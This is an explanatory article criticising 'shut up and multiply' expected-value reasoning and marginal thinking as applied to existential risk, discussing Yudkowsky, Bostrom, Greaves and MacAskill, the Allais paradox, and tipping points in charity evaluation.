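# Criticism of "shut up and multiply" reasoning and marginal thinking in setting priorities among existential risks

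## What does "shut up and multiply" mean, and why do people accept it?

"Shut up and multiply" is the advice that, when lives are at stake, people should calculate the expected value of each option and choose the best one, even if the answer feels wrong. The phrase comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, who argued for the approach in blog essays in 2007 and 2008. Those essays became core reading on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning. This way of thinking is also common in effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or time.

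The advice matters most, and draws the most criticism, when people apply it to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Because the future could hold far more people than are alive today, a small reduction in this risk can have a higher expected value than nearly every other use of resources. Critics doubt the probabilities and population figures used in the calculation, the practice of ranking causes by what the next dollar would do in each (marginal thinking), and the moral assumption that twice as many lives are always worth twice as much. In ordinary cases, though, the argument for multiplying is good.

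### The terms

The expected value of an option is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *Expected Utility Maximization*, a page on an educational site about utilitarianism, describes a donor choosing between a charity that will certainly save one patient and one with a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second charity saves 10 lives in expectation (0.01 × 1,000), ten times as many as the first.

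Expected utility works the same way, except that it replaces the raw count of dollars or lives with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. In *Allais Malaise*, one of the 2008 essays, Yudkowsky compares a coin flip between $30,000 and $20,000 with one between $26,000 and $24,000. Both average $25,000. But if utility grows with the logarithm of money, so that every doubling of money adds the same amount of utility, the first gamble is only as good as a sure $24,495 and the second is as good as a sure $24,980. Economists call a utility function concave if its curve flattens as the quantity grows, as this one does.

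Total utilitarianism is the moral theory that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being, counting everyone's equally. It ranks ten people at well-being level 5 (a total of 50) above eight people at level 6 (a total of 48), even though each of the eight is better off.

Marginal value is the extra good that one more unit of money or effort does, given what everyone else is already doing. If every bed in a district already has a mosquito net, spending another $1,000 on nets there does almost nothing, even if the first $1,000 saved many lives.

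### Four hundred lives or a chance of five hundred

Yudkowsky's standard example appears in *Feeling Moral*, the book version of an essay from January 2008. Something is killing people, and there are resources for only one of two plans. The cautious plan saves 400 lives for certain. The risky plan has a 90% chance of saving 500 and a 10% chance of saving nobody. Yudkowsky reports that most people choose the cautious plan, although the risky one saves 0.9 × 500 = 450 lives in expectation.

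The same plans can also be described by how many people die. Under the cautious plan, 100 people die for certain. Under the risky plan, there is a 90% chance that no one dies and a 10% chance that 500 do. A majority now prefers the risky plan. Both descriptions give the same outcomes, so at least one of the two answers must come from the wording. Yudkowsky concludes that people's discomfort with the gamble should carry no weight, because it "isn't even a feather in the scales" against a human life.

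The reversal is good evidence that feelings are an unreliable guide here. It does not by itself show which of the two answers is wrong, since a person could become consistent by choosing the cautious plan under both descriptions. Yudkowsky's case for the gamble depends on a remark he makes in parentheses, that "Lives saved don't diminish in marginal utility".

Part of the support for "shut up and multiply" comes from research on scope insensitivity, the tendency of people's concern to stay flat as a problem grows. Yudkowsky collected the findings in *Scope Insensitivity* in 2007. William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds, and the groups answered $80, $78 and $88. Taken at face value, these answers mean that a bird is worth four cents when 2,000 are at risk and less than a twentieth of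 a cent when 200,000 are. Richard Carson and Robert Mitchell found something similar for human deaths. When they raised the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water by a factor of 600, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, the amount people would pay only quadrupled, from $3.78 to $15.23.

The usual explanation is that people picture one exhausted bird, however many birds there are, and pay according to how they feel about it. A rival explanation is that they are paying for a sense of having done their duty, which costs about the same for any number of birds.

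A reader of the essay fairly objected that willingness to pay also reflects a budget. Someone who would spend $100 to save ten swans cannot spend $1 million to save 100,000, and may sensibly offer a fair share of what the whole public ought to pay. This explains some of the flatness in the bird study. But it cannot explain why subjects in a study by David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues gave far more support to a health programme that would save 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 than to one that would save 4,500 in a camp of 250,000. Nor does it explain an Israeli experiment that Yudkowsky takes from the psychologist Paul Slovic. People in that experiment gave much more to treat one sick child than to treat a group of eight that included the child, even though the target sum was the same.

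### The Allais preferences and the money pump

Another line of support does not depend on large numbers. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais showed that people's choices between gambles systematically conflict with expected utility theory. In Allais's version, as *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* describes it, people prefer $1 million for sure to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Later experimenters have reproduced the pattern many times.

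Yudkowsky's version, in *The Allais Paradox*, has easier numbers:

- 1A: $24,000 for certain. 1B: a 33/34 chance of $27,000, otherwise nothing.
- 2A: a 34% chance of $24,000. 2B: a 33% chance of $27,000.

Most people prefer 1A to 1B and 2B to 2A. Take any utility function at all, and start its scale at zero for winning nothing, which changes no choice. Write s for the utility of $24,000 and t for the utility of $27,000. Preferring 1A means that

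s > 33/34 × t.

Multiply both sides by 0.34:

0.34 × s > 0.33 × t.

The left side is now the expected utility of 2A and the right side that of 2B, so anyone who prefers 1A must also prefer 2A. No utility curve, however concave, fits the common pattern. The pattern violates the axiom of independence. Under this axiom, if X is better than Y, then a given chance of X is better than the same chance of Y, provided the rest of the gamble is the same.

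Allais thought the axiom was at fault. Yudkowsky answers with a money pump, a sequence of trades that drains money from a person with inconsistent preferences. At noon someone rolls a hundred-sided die, and the game ends with no prize if it shows more than 34. Otherwise, five minutes later, a switch decides what the player gets: setting A pays $24,000, and setting B pays $27,000 with probability 33/34. The switch starts at A. Before noon the player faces the choice between 2A and 2B, prefers 2B, and pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the die shows 12, the game continues and the choice is now between 1A and 1B. The player prefers 1A and pays another penny to move the switch back to A, so they have spent two cents to return to the original setting.

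Circular preferences lead to the same trouble more directly. *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A, and a dean who charges $20 for each swap. After three swaps, the professor has the original contract again but has lost $60.

A common objection to money pump arguments is that a person who foresees the whole sequence of trades can decline the first one. *A Deluxe Money Pump*, by Dougherty, modifies the pump for circular preferences to block this objection. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Zut Allais!* (2008), a reader also objects that a once-in-a-lifetime choice has no long run over which losses could accumulate.

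*On expected utility, part 2* argues for multiplying from single choices, without appealing to the long run. Suppose you prefer a coin flip that saves five people on heads to saving one person for certain, and a coin flip that saves fifteen to saving five for certain. If you won the first flip, you would trade the five guaranteed rescues for the second flip. So you should prefer the two flips together, a 25% chance of saving fifteen, to one certain rescue, even though you will probably save nobody. The argument needs only these two modest preferences and the assumption that winning the first bet does not change your view of the second. That assumption is much the same as the independence axiom, and it is hard to give up. The two preferences are easier to reject, because they already imply something about how fast value rises with the number of lives saved.

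### Torture and dust specks

The first and most notorious application was *Torture vs. Dust Specks*, from 30 October 2007. In it, Yudkowsky asked whether it would be worse for one person to be tortured for 50 years or for 3^^^3 people each to get a dust speck in the eye. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, about 7.6 trillion threes high. Yudkowsky answered that the specks are worse.

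Many readers found this absurd, but Bentham's Bulldog (2026) defends it in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* with an example about hot water. It is terrible for one person to be in water at 200 degrees, but surely worse for 100 people to be in water at 199.99 degrees, and worse again for 10,000 people at 199.98. After 9,000 such steps, 10^18,000 people are in water at 110 degrees, the temperature of a very hot bath. Suppose every step makes things worse, and "worse than" is transitive (whatever is worse than B is also worse than anything that B is worse than). Then enough mild discomfort is worse than one person's agony. To avoid this conclusion, one has to reject transitivity or name a step at which an imperceptible cooling outweighs any increase in the number of victims.

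Some people accept such a step. One commenter on the post compares pain to radiation, where a single gamma ray can dislodge an electron but a trillion radio waves never will. But if no number of mild pains can outweigh torture, then, as Bentham's Bulldog points out, even the faintest chance of preventing one torture should take priority over sparing everyone on Earth a stubbed toe. In practice, mild pains would never affect a decision, because there is always some tiny chance of agony to consider.

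### What Yudkowsky accepts, and a later qualification

Paul Gowder complained that this reasoning rested on unargued utilitarian intuitions. Yudkowsky replied in *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* by asking which utilitarianism Gowder meant and listing seven candidates.

| Claim | Yudkowsky's answer |
|---|---|
| Good consequences alone settle which actions are right | Unsure about the phrasing |
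| Praiseworthy actions depend on justified expectations of good consequences | "True, I guess", though nobody should worry about earning praise |
| A 50% chance of something bad should weigh exactly half as much as the bad thing itself | Accepts |
| Virtuous actions always correspond to maximising expected utility under some utility function | Rejects |
| Two harmful events are worse than one | Accepts |
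| Two separate harms to different people are exactly twice as bad as one | Accepts |
| However much worse A is than B, some tiny chance of A is preferable to B for certain | Accepts |

The slogan covers only how to weigh quantities and probabilities once a person cares about an outcome, so it is narrower than a complete moral theory. Yudkowsky allows that what makes a single life or a piece of music valuable may be as complicated as anyone likes.

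LessWrong's own reference pages have softened the advice over time. An older entry, LessWrong's *Shut up and multiply*, describes it as the ability "to trust the math even when it feels wrong". In the version last updated in 2021, *Shut Up and Multiply*, Yudkowsky, Nesov and colleagues say the skill applies if you can tell that the intuition probably went wrong and the calculation did not. If you are not sure, they recommend "do the math, then go with your gut" until you have more experience. This is a large concession. In the 400-or-500 case, it is easy to tell that intuition went wrong, because rewording the question flips the answer. But it is hard to see how anyone could get the needed experience with an event that can happen at most once, such as human extinction.

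### Coherence does not make value proportional to lives

The money-pump argument and the claim that two harms are exactly twice as bad as one are separate parts of the case, but people often conflate them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences between gambles satisfy a few axioms, including transitivity and independence, then the person maximises the expectation of some utility function. The theorem does not restrict that function's shape. Yudkowsky makes this point about money in *Allais Malaise*, where he insists that expected utility is not expected dollars. Someone who needs exactly $24,000 for a lifesaving operation should take 1A and 2A, someone who is already rich should take 1B and 2B, and both pairs of choices are coherent.

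The same freedom exists for lives. Here is the choice between 400 lives and a 90% chance of 500 under three utility functions, each counting only the people the plan saves:

| Utility of saving n people | 400 for certain | 90% chance of 500 | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 400 | 450 | Risky |
| Square root of n | 20.00 | 20.12 | Risky, just |
| Natural logarithm of (n + 1) | 5.99 | 5.59 | Cautious |

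A planner with the logarithmic function picks the cautious plan whether someone describes it in terms of lives saved or deaths. This planner multiplies correctly, and no money pump works on them. Showing that the planner is wrong requires a moral argument about the worth of lives.

The theorem also fixes one person's utilities only up to the choice of a zero point and a unit, much as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. *Why I am not a utilitarian* (2011), a blog essay by a LessWrong reader, uses the example of Bob, who gets 5 units from an ice cream, and Alice, who gets 12 from a sunset. The units belong to different scales, so the sum of 17 means nothing. Adding welfare across people requires some way of comparing one person's welfare with another's, which the axioms do not supply. Counting lives, as Yudkowsky does, is one reasonable way, but the axioms do not require it.

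Yudkowsky's main moral argument for valuing lives in proportion to their number is that the worth of saving a life here should not depend on how many people exist on the other side of the planet. Saving three lives is therefore worth 1 + 1 + 1. Another argument is that valuing each additional life less can lead to fewer lives saved over repeated decisions. A donor with $100 who does this, and who judges each project separately, may prefer five $20 projects that save 5,000 people each to a single $100 project that saves 50,000, and will save half as many people as a result.

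These arguments are persuasive at the scale of ordinary charity, where a concave function hardly matters, provided it applies to the whole population and not to each rescue separately. In a world of eight billion, 500 more survivors move the total such a short way along the curve that it is practically straight there, and the risky plan again comes out ahead. A contributor to *Should we go all in on existential risk* similarly argues that one person's donations do too little to reduce a problem like world poverty for the curve to matter.

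The answer can change when the people at risk are all of humanity. Skeptic Ink's *Orbital Altruism* (2015) moves Yudkowsky's example to a ship carrying the last 5,000 humans in cold storage, with one person awake to decide. That person can save 4,000 for certain, or take a 90% chance of saving all 5,000 and a 10% chance of losing them all. Counting only expected survivors favours the gamble, 4,500 to 4,000. But suppose 4,000 people are enough to rebuild, and let V be the value of humanity's having a future, in units of one life. The cautious option is then worth 4,000 + V and the gamble 0.9 × (5,000 + V). The cautious option is better whenever V is more than 5,000, which is a low value for the entire human future. The uneasy feeling about the gamble was right in this case, because the quick multiplication wrongly left out the value of that future.

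The main question is then how much weight V should carry, which coherence does not determine. If value rises in proportion to the number of lives, V may be astronomically large. If each additional life adds less value than the last, V may be modest, and if value is bounded, even 3^^^3 dust specks need not outweigh one torture. Bounded value functions are consistent, though they have problems of their own.

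### Dividing instead of multiplying

Yudkowsky noticed that people care a lot about one person in front of them and hardly more about millions, and concluded that they should multiply their concern for the one by the number of people. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-time LessWrong contributor, started from the same mismatch in a short 2010 essay, "Shut Up and Divide?", but reasoned in the opposite direction. Dai's concern for humanity as a whole was limited, so the share belonging to any one stranger had to be tiny. Dai realised that this was why the murder trial of Amanda Knox, which other LessWrong readers were following passionately, had seemed so uninteresting.

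The two procedures can give very different results. Suppose a person would give $100 to rescue one stranger and $1,000 to help all eight billion people alive. Multiplying the first figure gives humanity a value of $800 billion. Dividing the second gives the stranger a value of about an eighth of a millionth of a dollar. Both results are consistent, so consistency alone is no reason to prefer one. The fact that concern doesn't grow in proportion to numbers isn't enough to show a mistake either. Someone who wouldn't pay a hundred times the ticket price to see the same film a hundred times expects to get bored and hasn't made an arithmetic error.

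The quick reply that human sympathy evolved in small groups does not show that people should trust its response to one person and extend it. The taste for sugar and the suspicion of outsiders evolved in the same groups, and people should not extend those.

The best reply is that when people get to know someone, they find reasons to wish that person well, and those reasons existed before they met. Indifference to a stranger is then mostly a failure to see reasons that exist. The research on scope insensitivity fits this account well. People offer about the same amount to save 200,000 birds as 2,000 because they cannot picture either flock, so their offers are poor evidence of what the larger flock is worth. Dividing means adjusting the better informed judgement to match the less informed one.

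Dai was not convinced, because fathers care more about their own children, even ones they have never met, than about other people's, and many couples care less for each other as the years pass. This suggests that concern depends more on kinship and alliance than on knowledge. Dai is probably right about how people feel, but the reply is about what reasons they have. A father's tie to his own child gives him a reason to do more for that child, but no reason to think that a stranger's child matters less to the world. So the reply supports serious concern for strangers, the millionth as much as the first, but doesn't settle how much of their lives people should devote to helping them.

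## How does the calculation make existential risk the top priority, and why might the same step undermine it?

On the ship carrying the last 5,000 humans, the right choice depended on V, the value of humanity having a future. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, estimated V in two papers. Anyone who follows the advice to multiply using his estimates will rank existential risk above other causes.

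### What counts as an existential catastrophe

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom applies the term "existential risk" to intelligent life that began on Earth, whether or not it is still biologically human. Extinction is one of four ways such life could lose most of its potential. Humanity could also stagnate permanently, reach advanced technology but use it in an irreparably bad way, or use it well at first and ruin its prospects later.

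The yardstick is technological maturity, which Bostrom defines as economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. A mature civilisation could settle other star systems, redesign human biology and build conscious minds out of computer hardware. These are old hopes of transhumanism, a movement to overcome human limitations with technology.

So the calculation starts from transhumanist assumptions. If people lived on Earth in peace and comfort for another billion years with roughly today's technology, Bostrom would class that as permanent stagnation, which he considers comparable in seriousness to extinction. He adds that permanently preventing radical changes to human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe.

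### The cost of one second's delay

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, starts from the energy that stars pour into empty space, which an advanced civilisation could use to support happy lives. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars (a one followed by 13 zeros). Bostrom estimates that one star could power 10^42 computer operations per second and that a human brain performs about 10^17. The supercluster could therefore run

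10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38

human minds at a time. If each lives for a century, every century's delay in settling the supercluster costs 10^38 lives, or about 10^29 per second. With biological people instead, 10^10 of them around each star, the supercluster holds 10^23, and a second's delay costs a little over 10^13 lives. Moving from flesh to computer hardware thus raises the stakes a million billion times.

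Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though the cost of delay seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could bring settlement forward by decades at most. Losing a 1% chance of a billion-year future is as bad as losing 1% of those years, so a utilitarian should accept a delay of 10 million years to cut existential risk by one percentage point. Bostrom coined his title phrase, *astronomical waste*, for the cost of delay, but later writers have mostly used it for the loss from extinction, according to the effective altruism wiki's entry on the term.

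Bostrom also considers utilitarians with a person-affecting view, who care only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. For them, sudden extinction would cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives. Bostrom puts this loss in the same range as those from poverty, hunger and disease, so existential risk gets no automatic priority. But he then argues that it would be overconfident to give less than a 1% chance that some people alive today will survive until humanity settles space, through a cure for ageing or a leap in machine intelligence. A 1% chance of billions of years of excellent life is astronomically valuable too. For this group, the priority of existential risk therefore depends entirely on a transhumanist scenario. They also have a reason to hurry, since only people who live long enough would benefit.

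Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, calls the movement a "Trojan horse for transhumanism" and treats Bostrom's 2003 argument as its guiding text. The two movements do share some aims, which is a good reason to examine closely which numbers come from transhumanist assumptions, but the overlap doesn't show that any of the numbers are wrong.

### Checking Bostrom's arithmetic

The 2013 paper begins with a more modest future, in which one billion people live on Earth for another billion years. That makes 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a century each. Bostrom then supposes that someone reduces existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, for example from 20% to 19.999999%. As a fraction this is 10^-6 × 10^-2 = 10^-8, so the expected gain is

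10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives.

Bostrom describes the result as at least a hundred times the value of a million lives, or 100 million lives. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that the calculation works only for reducing the total risk over the whole billion years, which is far harder than reducing this century's risk.

Bostrom's larger case uses 10^54 years of life for emulations of human brains running on computers, or 10^52 lives of ordinary length. He gives this figure only a 1% chance of being correct and considers a reduction in risk of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, which is 10^-9 × 10^-9 × 10^-2 = 10^-20. The expected gain is

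10^52 × 10^-2 × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives.

But Bostrom gives the gain as "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10^11 × 10^9 = 10^20 lives. This published figure is too small by a factor of ten billion.

The error is on the cautious side, so correcting it strengthens Bostrom's argument on its own terms. In ordinary charity, an error of this size would be impossible to miss, because it would turn a cost of $4,000 per life into $40 trillion. Here, 10^20 and 10^30 lives both far exceed the number of people who have ever lived and lead to the same advice, so people's usual sense of proportion doesn't help them catch the mistake.

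Bostrom suggests that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk could be worth more than saving a billion lives. He adds that if someone did save a billion people, the effect on existential risk, good or bad, would almost certainly matter more than the lives saved. If 10^50 expected lives are at stake, any change in risk larger than 10^-41 outweighs a billion lives. Nobody could tell whether such a small change raised or lowered the risk. This is one source of the worry about cluelessness, the inability to say whether an action's total long-run effects are good or bad.

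### Maxipok

Bostrom condenses the argument into a rule he calls Maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The rule follows from expected value if every OK outcome is worth about V and every catastrophe about zero. An action with probability p of leading to an OK outcome then has an expected value of p × V. Since V is the same for every action, the best action is the one with the highest p, however large V is. But when the alternative is an ordinary good such as a malaria programme, the answer depends on the size of V.

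Maxipok is easy to confuse with maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Every option could end in extinction, so maximin favours whatever would be best if extinction were coming anyway, which Bostrom says would require people to start partying as if there were no tomorrow.

Bostrom offers Maxipok only as a rule of thumb for impartial altruism, and accepts that there are other moral ends. The rule also works less well if the futures in which humanity survives differ greatly in value. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) rejects it mainly for this reason.

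### Existential risk against bed nets

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the Oxford philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important choices today. To compare costs, they take their benchmark from GiveWell, a charity evaluator. GiveWell estimates that distributing insecticide-treated bed nets saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They treat this as roughly the most good that money can do in the near future.

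For the size of the future they use six scenarios.

| Where people live | Future lives, biological | Future lives, with digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| The Solar System | 10^27 | 10^30 |
| The Milky Way | 10^36 | 10^45 |

When the numbers are this far apart, the largest scenario with any real probability supplies nearly all of the average. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way contributes 10^32 expected lives, regardless of the other scenarios. Greaves and MacAskill use 10^24 as their main estimate. They also try 10^18 and a "restricted" estimate of 10^14, which assigns zero probability to space settlement and digital minds.

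Next they need the effect of spending. For artificial intelligence, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of well-aimed work would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. Together these give a reduction in risk of 10^-5 per $1 billion, or 10^-12 per $100. Multiplying by the three population estimates, and doing the same for asteroids and pandemics, gives the expected lives saved per $100:

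| Spending on | 10^24 future people | 10^18 | 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Health systems that can stop pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bed nets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the main estimate, nets do at least ten million times worse than work on existential risk. In the last column, asteroid detection does about 800 times worse than nets, and pandemic work does slightly worse. Only AI safety still does better than nets, and it is the one for which Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence. The catastrophe they have in mind also involves superintelligence, so their estimate of the risk includes a transhumanist scenario that they removed from the population estimate.

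The case for some of this work depends only on a very long future on Earth, though. With Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future lives on Earth, the same calculation implies that pandemic spending saves about 2 lives per $100, some eighty times as many as bed nets. If only the eight billion people alive today count, AI safety saves 0.008 lives per $100, about a third as many as nets, which is close enough that changing one assumption could reverse the order. According to *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, Scott Alexander and Matthew Yglesias argue that the danger to people now living and their grandchildren is reason enough to act, so strong longtermism makes no practical difference.

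But it does affect which projects are worth funding. With 10^24 future people, spending $100 on a project that lowers the risk of extinction by only 2.5 × 10^-26 does as much good as spending it on bed nets. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* calculates that it would then be worth spending the entire annual output of the United States to lower existential risk by five parts in a quadrillion. Nobody could distinguish a project that lowered the risk by so little from one that did nothing or did slight harm.

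### The central criticism

The following argument is a reconstruction from several authors, and no single critic gives it in full. Some of its support comes from caveats that Bostrom, Greaves and MacAskill make themselves.

1. People have good reason to trust expected-value calculations in ordinary cases, such as a choice between health charities.
2. Multiplication is reliable in those cases because the possible outcomes are finite, the probabilities have evidence behind them, similar choices come up repeatedly, effects scale smoothly with effort, and people agree about who counts.
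3. Extinction and transhumanist scenarios break each of these conditions.
4. So the confidence that people have gained in ordinary cases does not carry over to existential risk.

The third premise is much better supported for some conditions than for others. Both sides agree that evidence for the probabilities is lacking. Bostrom accepts that much of this century's existential risk may lie in speculative scenarios for which no rigorous method can give precise probabilities. Asteroids are a partial exception, because the estimate of their risk draws on an actual count. By 2012 NASA's Spaceguard Survey had tracked more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, for $71 million.

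Repetition evens out luck, so a programme that hands out millions of nets will save roughly the expected number of people, though the argument from single rescues supports multiplying even without this. Repetition also lets people find out when their estimates are wrong. Charities that can measure their results drop what fails and improve what works, so their estimates get better over time. With extinction there is, in Bostrom's words, "no opportunity to learn from failure", and there is no substitute for it. Bostrom has suggested watching for signposts instead, such as the degree of international cooperation, but *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* replies that nobody can check how closely a signpost tracks the risk.

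Disagreement about who counts affects the totals more than anything else. The 2013 calculation assumes that creating a happy person is as valuable as preserving one, and the 10^52 figure also assumes that computer emulations would have experiences. Bostrom's own examples of existential catastrophe include a rich and capable future in which machines have replaced humans but feel nothing. A galaxy full of computers could therefore be close to the best possible outcome or among the worst, depending on whether the computers are conscious. That is an unsolved problem, and the case for giving children bed nets does not depend on it.

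The assumption that benefits scale smoothly with spending is harder to judge. Greaves and MacAskill treat a $10,000 donation as buying one hundred-thousandth of what $1 billion buys. They call this reasoning "naive" but approximately correct, because returns usually diminish, which would make small early donations worth more than their share. Smooth scaling is plausible for an asteroid survey, where each night of observation covers a little more sky, but less obviously right for a treaty that either passes or fails.

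The condition about finite outcomes is the weakest part of the premise for these papers, since 10^52 is finite. Problems arise once someone assigns any nonzero probability to an infinite future, a possibility Bostrom sets aside in a footnote to each paper. The 2013 footnote also lists "extremely small chances" among the unresolved problems, although the argument it accompanies relies on a chance of 10^-20.

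### High stakes as a reason to calculate

Defenders' first answer is that high stakes make careful calculation more necessary. A donor who buys bed nets and refuses to estimate the probability of preventing extinction is still acting as if that probability were low. Writing the numbers down shows how low it would have to be for nets to be the better choice. In Greaves and MacAskill's calculation for AI, nets have the higher expected value if there will be only 10^14 future people, the chance of catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that chance. They think it would be unreasonable to believe all three.

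Lack of evidence is not reassuring either. Bostrom compares the situation to not knowing whether a cave contains a hungry lion, in which case one should treat the cave as dangerous. Feelings are also likely to be least reliable for existential risks, because scope insensitivity should be most severe for the largest numbers. Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky's observation that people who would never consider hurting a child may hear about an existential risk and wonder whether the human species deserves to survive.

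This is a good answer to anyone who would leave extinction to gut feeling. It is less effective against a critic who also wants to be careful and asks how well such decisions usually turn out. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* gives the example of an investor who expects Indian shares to beat every other market. Putting everything into them has the highest expected return by the investor's own estimates, but people who act on such estimates tend to do worse than people who diversify. Bostrom concedes something similar about institutions, warning that clumsy attempts at foresight could serve as an excuse for aggression or repression and could easily increase existential risk overall.

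If the broken conditions only add noise to the result, the product is still the best available guess, and the defender is right to use it. But if they bias it in one direction, multiplying the same inputs more carefully won't help. There is some reason to suspect an upward bias, because mistakes about the size of the future don't cancel out. If the expected future is 10 billion people per century for a million years, adding a 50% chance of no future people only halves the total, as Greaves and MacAskill point out. Adding a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years multiplies it by 100. Overestimating the chance of a vast future by one percentage point can therefore distort the total far more than overestimating the chance of no future people by 50 points.

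## When does reasoning about the next unit of effort go wrong?

When Greaves and MacAskill estimate what $100 achieves, they assume that benefits scale smoothly with spending. This is reasonable for mosquito nets, because half as many nets protect about half as many people. Several critics argue that effective altruists compare causes by a method that suits nets, even when the work succeeds or fails as a whole.

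### Predicting the next dollar from the last one

Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, describe how charity evaluators estimate marginal value. The simpler way is to divide a programme's total benefits by its total costs. If a charity has spent $10 million and saved 2,500 lives, each life has cost $4,000. But this is an average, and the latest dollars may have done less than the first ones. A more careful evaluator divides the most recent change in benefits by the corresponding change in costs. If the charity spent an extra $1 million last year and saved 200 more lives, a life at the margin cost $5,000. The evaluator then predicts that the next dollar will do about as much as the last, until the charity runs out of room to use more money. Côté and Steuwer call this "myopic marginalism".

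The prediction is sound if benefits grow continuously with the size of a programme, so that a slightly larger budget never makes an enormous difference. Not every funder relies on it. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, says on its web page *Cost-Effectiveness* that it compares grants using different methods for measurable health programmes and for research and advocacy.

Côté and Steuwer limit their criticism to charities that fight global poverty. Work on existential risk has no record of past returns to extrapolate, but its funders must still assume something about how results scale with effort, and they can make the same mistake in that assumption.

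### Two farmers and a rock

In Côté and Steuwer's example, a farmer, Mnemosyne, wants to clear a rock from a field. Neither she nor her wife, Scathach, can lift it alone, but together they can. If we credit each person with what changes when she arrives, Mnemosyne adds nothing and Scathach adds one lifted rock, although both were necessary. If Mnemosyne judged the next worker by what the first achieved, she would hire nobody and leave every rock in the field.

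The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, corrects for who happened to join first by averaging each party's contribution over all the orders in which the parties could join.

| Order of arrival | Mnemosyne adds | Scathach adds |
|---|---|---|
| Mnemosyne, then Scathach | 0 | 1 |
| Scathach, then Mnemosyne | 1 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Suppose five identical workers arrive. The second to arrive always adds all the value, and each worker is second in a fifth of the possible arrival orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/5. A team of two yields 1/2 per worker and a team of one yields nothing, so two is the best number to hire. Mnemosyne can work this out only because she knows that a rock takes two people.

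### Norms that collapse

Charities that try to change social norms usually don't know the equivalent number. Côté and Steuwer's main case is female genital mutilation, which persists partly because men in some communities refuse to marry women who have not undergone it. Every family would be better off if they all stopped, but no family wants to stop alone. In the two-player version, if the other player conforms, conforming is worth −1 and refusing −3. If the other player refuses, refusing is worth 4 and conforming −4. Each player therefore does best by copying the other, so a community can get stuck in the worse outcome, where everyone conforms.

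These payoffs imply a tipping point. In a large community, let p be the share of families that refuse, and suppose each family's payoff is its average over all the others. Refusing is then worth −3(1 − p) + 4p = 7p − 3, and conforming is worth −(1 − p) − 4p = −1 − 3p. Refusing is the better choice when p is above 0.2. An evaluator who arrives when 15% refuse will find that refusing families are worse off than conforming ones (−1.95 against −1.45) and may conclude that the campaign does harm, even though the practice would end if the share refusing rose above 20%.

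Something like this happened with footbinding in China. Côté and Steuwer, drawing on the political scientist Gerry Mackie, write that the custom had lasted a thousand years and disappeared within a generation once a large enough minority gave it up.

People can plan for lumpy benefits when they know the size of the lump. A water treatment plant cleans nothing until someone has paid its fixed costs, but engineers can estimate those costs in advance. Nobody had a comparable estimate for ending footbinding, and since only China practised it, there was no earlier case to learn from. Côté and Steuwer conclude that a donor may reasonably support either mosquito nets or a group such as Girls Not Brides, which works to end child marriage. A test that detects the benefits of nets but misses tipping points can't show that nets are better.

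### When nobody knows the threshold

Not knowing where the tipping point lies is less of an obstacle than Côté and Steuwer suggest. Let B be the benefit of success, and suppose success needs T contributors, where T is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to N. If k other people will contribute whatever you do, and k is less than N, your contribution matters only if T is exactly k + 1. This has a probability of 1/N, and in that case your contribution brings about the whole benefit. Its expected value is therefore

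1/N × B = B/N.

If a campaign would save 10,000 lives and is equally likely to need any number of supporters from 1 to 1,000, each supporter up to the 1,000th saves 10 lives in expectation. The actual benefit comes all at once, when the campaign reaches the number it needs, so all but one of the supporters will add nothing.

The same model explains why a record of failure can mislead. Suppose 900 supporters have joined and nothing has changed. T must then lie between 901 and 1,000, so the next supporter has a 1 in 100 chance of making the campaign succeed and adds 100 lives in expectation, ten times as many as the first supporter did. This holds only if the campaign is sure to succeed with 1,000 supporters. If 900 failures suggest that no number will be enough, the estimate should fall.

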